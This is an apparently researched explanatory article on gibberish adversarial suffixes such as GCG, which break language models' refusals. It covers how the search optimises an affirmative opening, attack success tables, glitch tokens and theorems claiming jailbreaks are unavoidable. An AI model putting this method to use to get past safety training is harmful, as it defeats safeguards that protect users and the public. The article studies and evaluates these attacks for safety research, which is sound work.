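# Gibberish attack strings against language models: lasting vulnerability or passing artefact?

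## Machine-found attack strings and how they are made

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by a search program, that changes how a language model responds when it is added to the end of a request. Many of these strings look like nonsense to a person, with unrelated words, word fragments and punctuation run together. The right string can get a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, such as one for instructions to commit a crime. The best-known method for finding them is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether its success shows a deep weakness in the way developers train these models or a quirk of particular models that later ones will lose.

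### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chatbot produces all its text by repeating this process.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model is knowledgeable but a poor assistant. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, gave two reasons. Internet text probably contains few instructions paired with answers, so the model does not reliably follow instructions. A model that predicts this text accurately also reproduces its abuse and bias. Developers therefore train the model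 further (fine-tuning) on instructions with good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The model sees examples of such requests paired with refusals and generalises to requests it has never seen.

Zico Kolter, who helped develop GCG, argued in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this training does not erase the model's information about, say, building a bomb, and has only "plastered over" it. He meant this as an illustration and did not measure it. If he is right, an attacker only has to get past the refusal and does not have to supply the information.

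A jailbreak is any input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it is trained to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand. Some people told ChatGPT, for example, that they were studying the harms of language models and needed test cases of things a model should not say. Prompt injection is a related attack that targets the user. The attacker places text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to replace the user's instructions with their own. Kolter conceded that a chatbot does little damage by explaining how to hot-wire a car, since instructions are already online. He saw a more serious risk in larger systems that use a language model to process text from strangers.

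Both attacks can use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or built on purpose to make a trained model err. The idea comes mainly from research on image recognition. How hard such inputs are to find depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It explains that researchers assume this much access in order to test a system against the worst possible adversary. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interface that every user has.

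### Trigger search before chatbots

The search methods behind adversarial suffixes developed from attacks on text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. An early example, *HotFlip* (Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2017), was a white-box attack that could make a classifier err by changing a single character. It used the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error would change if a number in the computation changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to estimate which change to the input would increase the error most.

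Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended this from single inputs to whole datasets. They searched for one short sequence of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text it was added to, a property called universality. Three words placed in front of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found a six-token trigger after which 63 of 100 sampled continuations contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger also transferred, meaning that it worked on a model that was not used to find it, and the rate on this larger version of GPT-2 was 58%.

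Some of these triggers could be explained. On one task, they were words that occurred mostly under a single label in the training data, so the classifier had learned to associate them with that label. The GPT-2 trigger had no such explanation. Wallace and colleagues called it nonsensical and suggested that future research look for grammatical triggers.

A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a close variant of this search to study what language models had learned before any fine-tuning. The search looked for the prompts that best drew out this knowledge. The model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy using a machine-found prompt, against 85.2% with a hand-written one. In tests of factual recall, machine-found prompts led the model to rank the right answer first 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. Yet the winning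 prompts were mostly rows of words that no person would write, and Shin and colleagues listed the lack of interpretability among the method's drawbacks. This kind of search produces strings that look like gibberish whatever its purpose, and such strings were steering models towards correct answers three years before anyone used them to defeat refusals.

### Weak attacks or strong models?

None of this showed that the method would work on a safety-trained chatbot. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two leading automatic attacks, ARCA and GBDA. They let each attack choose thirty tokens freely and tested whether those tokens could make a model produce toxic words in an otherwise ordinary conversation. The attacker controlled only the user's message, and the chat program added a marker after it to open the assistant's turn. Some earlier attacks had assumed that the attacker's text would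 come immediately before the reply. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot fine-tuned to avoid such output. GBDA reached 1% against Vicuna.

These numbers are very weak evidence that safety training works, because the attacks can fail even when a successful input exists. Carlini and colleagues showed this by running the attacks on problems they already knew could be solved. They had used brute force, trying up to a million token sequences for each text, to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce some very unlikely next token. ARCA solved only 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. The tests used a small model and harmless outputs, so they could not show that Vicuna had a weakness.

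Some chatbots accept pictures, which a separate component turns into vectors of the same kind that the language model uses for tokens. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, which is not possible with text. Carlini and colleagues' image attacks succeeded every time on all the open models they tried. This was more direct evidence that some inputs could overcome the models' training, at least when they arrived as vectors. It did not show whether any sequence of actual words could do the same, but the researchers conjectured that a better text attack might be able to draw harmful output from a model trained to avoid it.

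### How GCG works

A group that included two of the same researchers published the better attack, GCG, that same summer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the parts of GCG had all existed before in similar forms, but they had found a combination that worked.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its answer with an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. They targeted only the beginning because a request has many possible answers, so any particular harmful text may be far less likely than others, and a text written for one request can't be reused for the next. Carlini and colleagues had already seen that a model that starts a harmful reply tends to continue it. The restatement was included because a search that rewarded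 only the word "Sure" might settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and do something innocent, which the model would also agree to do.

Write *x* for everything the model reads, meaning the request, the suffix and the fixed text that the chat program puts around them, and y₁ … yₖ for the tokens of the desired opening. GCG looks for the suffix that makes this loss as small as possible:

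L(x) = −log p(y₁ … yₖ | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

The vertical bar means "given". The loss is the negative log-probability of the opening, so it is large when the model is very unlikely to begin that way and would be zero if the model were certain to. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of an opening the made-up probabilities 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss is about 7.1. Nearly all of that comes from the first token, where the model is much more likely to start a refusal. If a change to the suffix raises that first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.9. To find a suffix that works on many requests, the search adds up the losses for several of them and looks for one string that lowers the total.

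Minimising this is hard because tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount, as they could with a pixel's brightness. An attacker can instead optimise the vectors that stand for tokens inside the model, which Zou and colleagues found almost trivially easy. But the resulting vectors generally do not correspond to any tokens, so they cannot be entered into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

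GCG searches over real tokens and uses the gradient as a rough guide. At every position in the suffix, the gradient gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. The estimate is unreliable because it holds only for tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, each changing a single token, measures the true loss for each, keeps the best and repeats the process from the new string. AutoPrompt works in much the same way but picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there. GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix, and this seemingly minor difference made it much more effective for the same amount of computation. Kolter described the method as "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradient information, which suggests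 that stronger attacks of this kind are possible.

### Why the strings are unreadable

A fluent sentence and a string of fragments get the same loss if they make the affirmative opening equally likely. Meaningless sequences vastly outnumber sentences. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10²² sequences of only five tokens, and very few of them are English. A search that minimises this loss alone will therefore nearly always produce a meaningless string. Such strings also tend to have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them a low probability.

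Changing the search objective changes the strings, which supports the view that the objective causes the gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search that also aimed for natural-looking text, and its triggers fooled classifiers while looking natural to people. Classifiers are an easier target than a safety-trained chatbot, but the result is still a reason to treat a GCG string's appearance and its effect separately. The string is unreadable because the search objective doesn't include naturalness, while its effect on the refusal comes from the model.

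Research habits may also explain why nobody had built GCG sooner. Zou and colleagues pointed out that junk text hardly counts as breaking a classifier, because a junk review has no correct label. Earlier researchers therefore focused on changes that preserved the text's meaning. This difficulty doesn't arise with a chatbot, which should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions whatever text is added to it, readable or not.

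### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG with white-box access on two fairly small open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each model, they used a small set of harmful requests to find one suffix, then tried that suffix on 100 other requests. In a harder task, the search had to find a suffix that made the model output a given harmful text word for word. The attack success rate is the share of requests the model complied with or, in the harder task, the share of texts it output exactly.

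| Search method | Vicuna, new requests | Llama-2, new requests | Vicuna, exact text | Llama-2, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 84% | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 98% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| GBDA | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

GBDA and PEZ, which optimise continuous quantities and convert them into tokens, almost entirely failed. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, did exactly as well as GCG on new requests to Vicuna once it was given the new objective. Much of Vicuna's apparent strength a few weeks earlier may therefore have come from the objectives attackers gave their searches, though Carlini and colleagues had set a different task and had not run AutoPrompt. Llama-2 is the better test of the search method itself, and GCG did much better than AutoPrompt on it.

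The 84% and 98% success rates include any response in which the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, even if the attempt was incorrect or useless. What counted as reasonable was partly a matter of human judgement. The figures also describe two small models from 2023, attacked by people who had their weights. Oddly, suffixes tailored to individual requests worked only 56% of the time on Llama-2, less often than the single suffix meant for all of them. Perhaps working on many requests at once keeps the search from getting stuck on a string that suits only one. Whatever the reason, a low score for one run of GCG does not show that no effective string exists. Carlini and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion about the older attacks.

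The strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen, though success rates varied widely. Blocking the published strings would not solve the problem, because the same program can keep producing new ones. On the paper's project page, Zou and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched" and raised the possibility that the nature of deep learning makes such attacks inevitable.

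They worried mainly because ten years of work in computer vision had not removed the problem there, but they did not claim to know that language models would follow the same course. In their own tests, the attacks succeeded less often against the newer commercial models. They admitted that this was some evidence against the gloomy prediction, although they suspected that the comparison was misleading. The most natural remedy was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the correct response to each attack. They asked whether this would eventually produce models that resist such strings, whether those models would still be as capable as before, and whether more of the ordinary safety training would already solve part of the problem.

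## What it would mean for the weakness to be real or to be an artefact

A developer who tries the 2023 strings on a new chatbot and sees them all fail may conclude that the weakness was an artefact. A researcher who runs a new search on the same chatbot and finds a working string may conclude that it was real. The two results are compatible, because they bear on different claims. The dispute runs together at least five:

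- Old strings keep working on new models.
- The search method keeps working, so that a fresh run on a new model still finds strings.
- Some working string exists for every model, whether or not anyone can find it.
- The strings exploit a cause that other failures share, such as the jailbreaks that people write by hand.
- Attackers would use such strings in preference to whatever else they could do.

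### Strings, searches and existence

The claims about old strings, search and existence are easy to confuse, but they can be defined fairly simply. A string works on a model M if M complies with at least half of a fixed set of harmful requests when the string follows each one. Let W(M) be the set of all strings of at most k tokens that work on M.

Let S be a set of strings that people found on earlier models. Old strings keep working if the share of S that also lies in W(M) stays above some chosen level t:

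|S ∩ W(M)| / |S| ≥ t

The existence claim is that for every model of some kind, such as every safety-trained chatbot, at least one gibberish string works as an attack. The search method keeps working if a run on a given model finds such a string within a set budget at least half the time. The budget could be the number of times the search may run the model.

Without the limit k, it would be trivial to show that an attack string exists. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that an attacker can type in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) uses a similar limit to define which outputs an attacker can reach. It reports that prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make a model produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage over 97% of the time,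 and the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. This result covers only a single harmless token, so it is weak evidence about refusals, but it shows how much a very short prompt can change a model's output.

If an old string works or a search succeeds, that proves attack strings exist for that model. Carlini and colleagues showed that failure proves much less. Llama-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of twenty tokens, too many to try them all.

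Whether a working string exists is therefore a separate question from how hard it is to find. Let C(M) be the smallest search budget at which a search against model M succeeds half the time. Every message encrypted with a 128-bit key can be opened by some sequence of 128 zeros and ones, but nobody worries about this because guessing the sequence would take far too long. If C(M) became that large, the existence of a working string would be of only mathematical interest. But C(M) depends on the search method, so it is only an upper limit on the real difficulty, and a better method can lower it suddenly, as GCG did when it improved on AutoPrompt against Llama-2.

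### An invented example

In a made-up example, researchers use a search budget B to find 100 attack strings on older models, and 60 of them work on a chatbot, model A. None of the 100 works on model A's successor. The researchers then search on the successor itself with a budget of 10B and find 40 new strings that work.

The claim that old strings keep working is false for the successor. The claim that working strings exist is true, and a single new string would have been enough to prove it, though only for this model. The search method works with a budget of 10B, but the researchers would have to run it with a budget of B to find out whether it still works.

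Working strings seem to have become harder to find. Each one took B/60 of search effort on model A and takes B/4 on the successor, which is fifteen times as much. This comparison is rough, because the researchers never searched on model A directly and might have found strings there with less effort. The developer may also have trained the successor on the 100 strings used in the re-test, in which case the fall from 60 to zero shows only that the training covered them.

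The number of new strings in the example, 40, doesn't show whether they exploit the same weakness as hand-written jailbreaks or some oddity of the successor's vocabulary. It also doesn't show whether attackers would spend fifteen times as much. That depends on their alternatives, and Rando and colleagues say that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs. An attacker who can write a convincing role-play may have no use for a search program, but one who can't write well or who needs thousands of different attacks might.

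### Glitch tokens, an artefact with a known cause

Glitch tokens are a useful test of these definitions because researchers know where the tokens came from. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models could not handle. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions answered similar requests with evasions, insults and unrelated words.

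Rumbelow and Watkins put each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary into a request of this sort. After a second round of tests on ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. They classed about 133 as "truly weird". Many of the others were fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". They could test every candidate only because each was a single token.

The cause lay in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary separately from the model, and often from different text. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp*, readers traced several of the odd names to members of a Reddit forum who count upwards together, one number per post. These members had posted so often that their usernames became tokens. The developers then probably left such posts out of the model's training data, so the model would have had almost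 no chance to learn what the tokens meant.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found strong support for this explanation. They searched a wide range of models for under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. Two of the models, GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B, share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built the tokenizer from the same data they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer but trained their model on other data, and the count for OLMo was 178. The explanation predicts this difference, although the models differ in other ways too.

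Later evidence fits neither simple story, because old strings often stopped working while the same search method kept turning up new ones. OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. Land and Bartolo found tokens that caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none of them seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer. The same kind of analysis also turned up new faulty tokens in GPT-4o, and every model Land and Bartolo tested had some, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

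A failure can outlast several generations of models and still be an artefact. Glitch tokens are an artefact because developers can remove their cause. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from data that resembles the model's training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Glitch tokens reappear when developers skip these steps.

Anyone who calls gibberish suffixes an artefact in this sense would likewise have to name a cause and show that removing it makes the search fail or become much harder. Under-trained tokens are a candidate, since Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use them to get around a model's safeguards. One could test this by barring the search from using such tokens and measuring how far C(M) rises. If C(M) hardly rose, the cause would have to be something else.

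### A proof that some prompt exists

Nobody can check 10⁹⁰ strings, so a general claim that attack strings exist needs a mathematical argument. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues gave the best-known one in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They conclude that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompt will bring the behaviour back. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and measure a model's behaviour by the average score of its next sentence. The proof needs three premises.

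1. The model is a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊, so that P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The weight α may be tiny but is greater than zero. One can picture P₋ as what the model learned from abusive websites.
2. The bad component is bad under every prompt. Its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
3. The two components stay distinguishable. In a text written by P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

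The rest follows from Bayes' rule. After the model has read a prompt *s*, the odds that its next sentence comes from the bad component are:

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Each sentence written by the bad component multiplies these odds by roughly e^β or more. Suppose that α is one in a million and β is 3, both invented figures. One sentence then multiplies the odds by about 20, and after five sentences the bad component is the likelier source by about three to one. In general, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that pushes the average score below γ + ε and whose length in sentences is:

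(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Safety training gives little protection here, because the required prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm. In the invented case, making the bad component a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only about 2.3 sentences.

The mixture premise assumes very little, since anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts. The other premises are much stronger. Wolf and colleagues say in their abstract that a prompt exists to elicit any behaviour the model has a finite probability of showing. The theorem is narrower, because it requires a component that behaves badly under every prompt, even one that tells it to behave well. A language model assigns some minute probability to practically any text, so it can have a small chance of producing a harmful sentence without containing such a component.

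Nobody knows how to extract a component from a model, so Wolf and colleagues could test only indirectly whether real models contain such components. As a stand-in, they fine-tuned a model to behave badly and sampled sentences from it. Llama-2 13B chat began to behave badly after it was fed a few of these sentences, close to the three that their estimates of α and β implied. Placing an instruction to behave well in front delayed this by about one sentence. The main test was about agreeableness, a personality trait, and another was about anti-immigration views, so the results are weak evidence about how models refuse dangerous requests.

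They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjectured that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

The theorem would hold even if every gibberish string stopped working. The prompts in its proof are ordinary sentences of the kind a badly behaved writer would produce. A gibberish suffix is improbable under both components. It could still shift the odds between them, since only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, but the proof doesn't imply that it will.

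The theorem also leaves open how much work it takes to find an attack prompt, since its formula gives only the length. An attacker who could sample from P₋ could find one easily, because Wolf and colleagues prove, with one further assumption, that most samples work if they are long enough. Attackers don't have P₋, but the Llama-2 experiment suggests that a fine-tuned stand-in can be good enough. The theorem also assumes that the only defences are the model's own training and the text in its context, so the guarantee doesn't cover systems that filter prompts first or strictly limit their length. Even an ordinary conversation makes the attack harder, because each refusal becomes part of the text and shifts the odds back towards the good component.

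Other impossibility arguments leave a similar gap. *Mission Impossible* (2024) has a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which assumes that an attacker can shift the model's distribution of answers by a limited amount. The result holds with high probability unless the model's answers are concentrated in an extremely safe region. The theorem therefore assumes part of what a sceptic would want demonstrated, that changes to a prompt can move the model that far. The paper does quantify one part of the attacker's effort. If a prompt draws out a harmful answer with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, or 1,000 if *p* is 0.001. This doesn't include the work of finding the prompt. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) argue in *Jailbreak Paradox*, a paper marked as work in progress, that no classifier can recognise every jailbreak. An imperfect classifier could still make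 attacks take far more effort.

### The case for a lasting weakness

People who think the weakness will last can accept that any particular string may stop working. Their strongest argument starts from Kolter's picture of safety training as plaster, in which some way around the refusal will always remain. On this view, patches change which inputs work but don't make the worst ones hard to find. Zou and colleagues leaned toward this view in 2023, when they urged researchers to consider "wholesale alternatives" to repairing models after the fact.

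Rando and colleagues give the fullest recent version of this argument. The problem remains unsolved for images, even though everyone agreed on what counted as an attack. They argue that it is harder for language models because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, no natural limit on what an attacker may type and no dependable way to search for the worst input. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack in general, but they object that this is progress in the average case, while security against the worst case has "barely improved". Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both works and the earlier *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, so these are not three independent opinions.

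This case is stronger for jailbreaks as a whole than for gibberish. Rando and colleagues themselves describe searches over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random. If that is right, gibberish strings could stop mattering in practice while other jailbreaks keep working.

### The case that models will outgrow it

Most support for the opposite view is weaker than a flat prediction. Rando and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) and Zaremba and colleagues (2025) for the observation that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors, but this trend could level off.

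In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave set out the hopeful argument without committing himself to it. He said there were 10,000 papers on adversarial examples and nobody yet knew how to solve the problem. But other problems, he said, had also defied more than a decade of research before more computing power and data largely solved them. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), which Gleave co-wrote, found that larger models gain substantially more from adversarial training.

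The most defensible version of this view is about C(M), so it can grant that W(M) is never empty. It holds that as models get better at recognising what a request asks for, C(M) rises past what any attacker would spend, and the remaining strings become as harmless as an encryption key no one has guessed.

Another argument is that chatbots have an easier job than image classifiers. A classifier must recognise guacamole but never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a chatbot can refuse to explain how to build explosives in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is a good reply about jailbreaks in general, but it does not show that gibberish suffixes will keep working, because an attacker can split up a request without one.

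Part of the disagreement is about what M stands for. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wondered on his blog whether Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had ever dealt with the 2023 suffix attacks. He pointed to its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, as relevant work. If a string works against the model alone but the screening stops it, W(M) contains the string when M is the model but not when M is the whole product. Someone worried about stolen or openly published weights will care about the model, while a company that sells access to a chatbot can reasonably care about the product.

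Gleave asked whether the first models capable of causing serious large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to relatively simple jailbreaks, and thought the answer "far from obvious". For gibberish strings, the answer depends on how fast C(M) rises from one model to the next. Measuring that rise requires running the best available search on each new model, at several budgets, and publishing the failures as well as the successes.

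## Whether the strings mean something to the model

How C(M) changes from one model to the next depends partly on why the strings work. A string might contain informative patterns that the model learned from its training data but people can't see. Other models trained on similar data would probably learn the same patterns. Or the string might be so unlike the training data that safety training never prepared the model for it, which would make its effect closer to an accident. Researchers often call the first case a feature and the second a bug, terms they took from a study of image classifiers.

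### Mislabelled photographs

By 2019, researchers knew that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifiers were responding to real patterns in the data. Many others had put the errors down to chance patterns in the training set or to the enormous number of possible images.

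They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. Suppose there are only two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of [y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too faint to see:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

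A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. In an invented example, a faint texture averages +0.5 in photographs of cats (*y* = +1) and −0.5 in photographs of dogs (*y* = −1), so its usefulness is 0.5. If an invisible change can shift the texture by 0.8 in either direction, its worst-case usefulness is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which means that on average it indicates the wrong animal. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the texture anyway, because training rewards anything that helps predict the label.

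To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. They added the altered picture to the training set as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

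The new classifier got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The new classifier got 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

A stricter version of the experiment addressed the possibility that the alterations had added a little of what people recognise as a cat. The new label now depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would fail on real photographs. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, but the first figure is still more than four times what guessing would give. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

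If the patterns are in the data, separately trained classifiers should learn many of the same ones, which would explain why adversarial images often transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled pictures. Adversarial images made for the original classifier most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures.

Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that did not transfer to other models, and nobody could train a good classifier on them. Ilyas and colleagues cite this work and accept that non-robust features need not be the only cause of models' vulnerability to adversarial images.

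### Harmless formats that break refusals

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* and extended the work in a later version, *Unleashing the Unseen* (2026). They began with 1,000 harmless prompts and used Llama-2 to put the answers into a fixed format, either verse or short numbered points. After filtering out anything harmful, they searched for a single suffix that would make a model answer any prompt in that format, and they did not target refusals in this search.

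They then added each suffix to 500 other harmless prompts and 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged whether the format appeared in responses to the harmless prompts and whether the model complied with the harmful requests.

| Model and type of suffix | Poem suffix: format appeared | Poem suffix: attack success | Structure suffix: format appeared | Structure suffix: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
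| Llama-2-7B, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B, vectors | 94.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tokens | 77.0% | 66.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

The two suffixes were about equally good at making Llama-2 use their formats, but only the one for numbered points overcame its refusals. Both overcame the refusals of Mistral, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weakly aligned.

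The most striking figures, 99.4% and 3.8%, come from suffixes made of embedding vectors, which the model uses internally to represent tokens. Nobody can type these vectors into a chatbot, so an attacker would need the model's weights and control over the program that runs it. Anyone with that access could instead fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Using vectors also weakens the argument about meaning, because a search that is not limited to real tokens might find a setting that produces both numbered points and compliance even if no text could. The 2024 version of the study used only vectors in this experiment, so it was open to that objection. The 2026 version repeated the experiment with real tokens. Attack success for the structure suffix on Llama-2 fell by about a third, from a near-perfect rate to 67.8%, while the poem suffix never worked. The contrast between the formats therefore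 still supports the argument, at least for two fairly small models.

Fine-tuning produced the same contrast without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless prompts and answers. When the answers were in numbered points, the fine-tuned model complied with 72.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 4.9% when the answers were in verse and 0.5% when they were randomly chosen harmless answers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so this is only weak evidence about strings, but it does suggest a real connection between answering in numbered points and failing to refuse.

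A simpler possible explanation for the suffix results is that the search found a way to make the model start answering, much as GCG does with its affirmative opening, since every target response in the search was an answer rather than a refusal. But this can't fully explain the results, because the poem suffix came from the same kind of search and did almost nothing to Llama-2's refusals. Perhaps a refusal is easier to write as a poem than as a list of steps. Zhao and colleagues make a related guess about another of their suffixes, that many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions.

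Zhao and colleagues also ran the search in the other direction, using 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers to find suffixes, which they then added to harmless prompts. Some of these suffixes imposed a style that nobody had asked for. With one of them, a request for three tips on staying healthy produced a BASIC program that printed advice to eat a variety of foods. Another made the model repeat itself. Each of these two suffixes imposed its style on more than half of harmless prompts and broke about 90% of refusals. Both were made of vectors, but one suffix made of tokens induced bullet points 78.6% of the time and had a 77.8% attack success rate. These may be the best examples, as they admit that not all their suffixes had a style they could recognise.

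Zhao and colleagues use "feature" differently from Ilyas and colleagues, who meant a pattern in the data that predicts the right label but that people can't see. Zhao and colleagues mean a style of response that anyone can recognise, and they leave open whether suffixes also exploit patterns that people would miss. The two ideas could be connected if nearly all the requests for numbered points in a chatbot's training data were harmless. Signs of such a request would then predict that the right response is to answer, and a suffix that supplied those signs could make the model more likely to answer. The pattern would be a non-robust feature in the original sense. But Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the training data contain this correlation.

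### Garbled text that models can read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan, Zhao and colleagues, including Kolter, claimed more broadly that strings that look like noise to people can carry content for language models.

They started from an ordinary sentence *S*, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search much like GCG then swapped tokens to find the garbled string from which models could best recover the original:

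S′ = the string x that maximises Σ log P_M(S | x, t)

The sum is over two models *M* (Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and several instructions *t*, such as one to translate the string into natural language.

To test whether other models could use the strings, Duan and colleagues wrote short passages about things that don't exist, so that no model could answer questions about them from memory. They garbled the passages and left the questions in plain English. Five models not used in the search answered an average of 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% when given the original passages and 54% when given passages that had only been shuffled and had symbols inserted. On 100 easy arithmetic problems, the models averaged 54% with the garbled versions, 88% with the originals and 27% with the shuffled ones. The search evidently added something that models could use, but the garbling still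 lost a good deal on problems where the relations between words matter.

The more surprising result came from fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and garbled the instructions but not the answers. They fine-tuned three models on this version and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on readable instructions. GPT-4o chose the better of the two models' responses, so a 50% win rate would mean they were equally good. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of the comparisons, an average of 49.71%. The paper elsewhere gives the average as 48.82%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

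This seems similar to the experiment with mislabelled photographs, but much of the effect of such fine-tuning may come from the answers. Duan and colleagues checked this by also training models with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions. On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% with either readable or garbled instructions and 58.2% with none. The equal scores are weak evidence that the garbled instructions meant something to this model, because it did almost as well without instructions. Llama-3-70B provides better evidence, because it scored 76.0% with readable instructions, 74.8% with garbled ones and only 63.1% with none.

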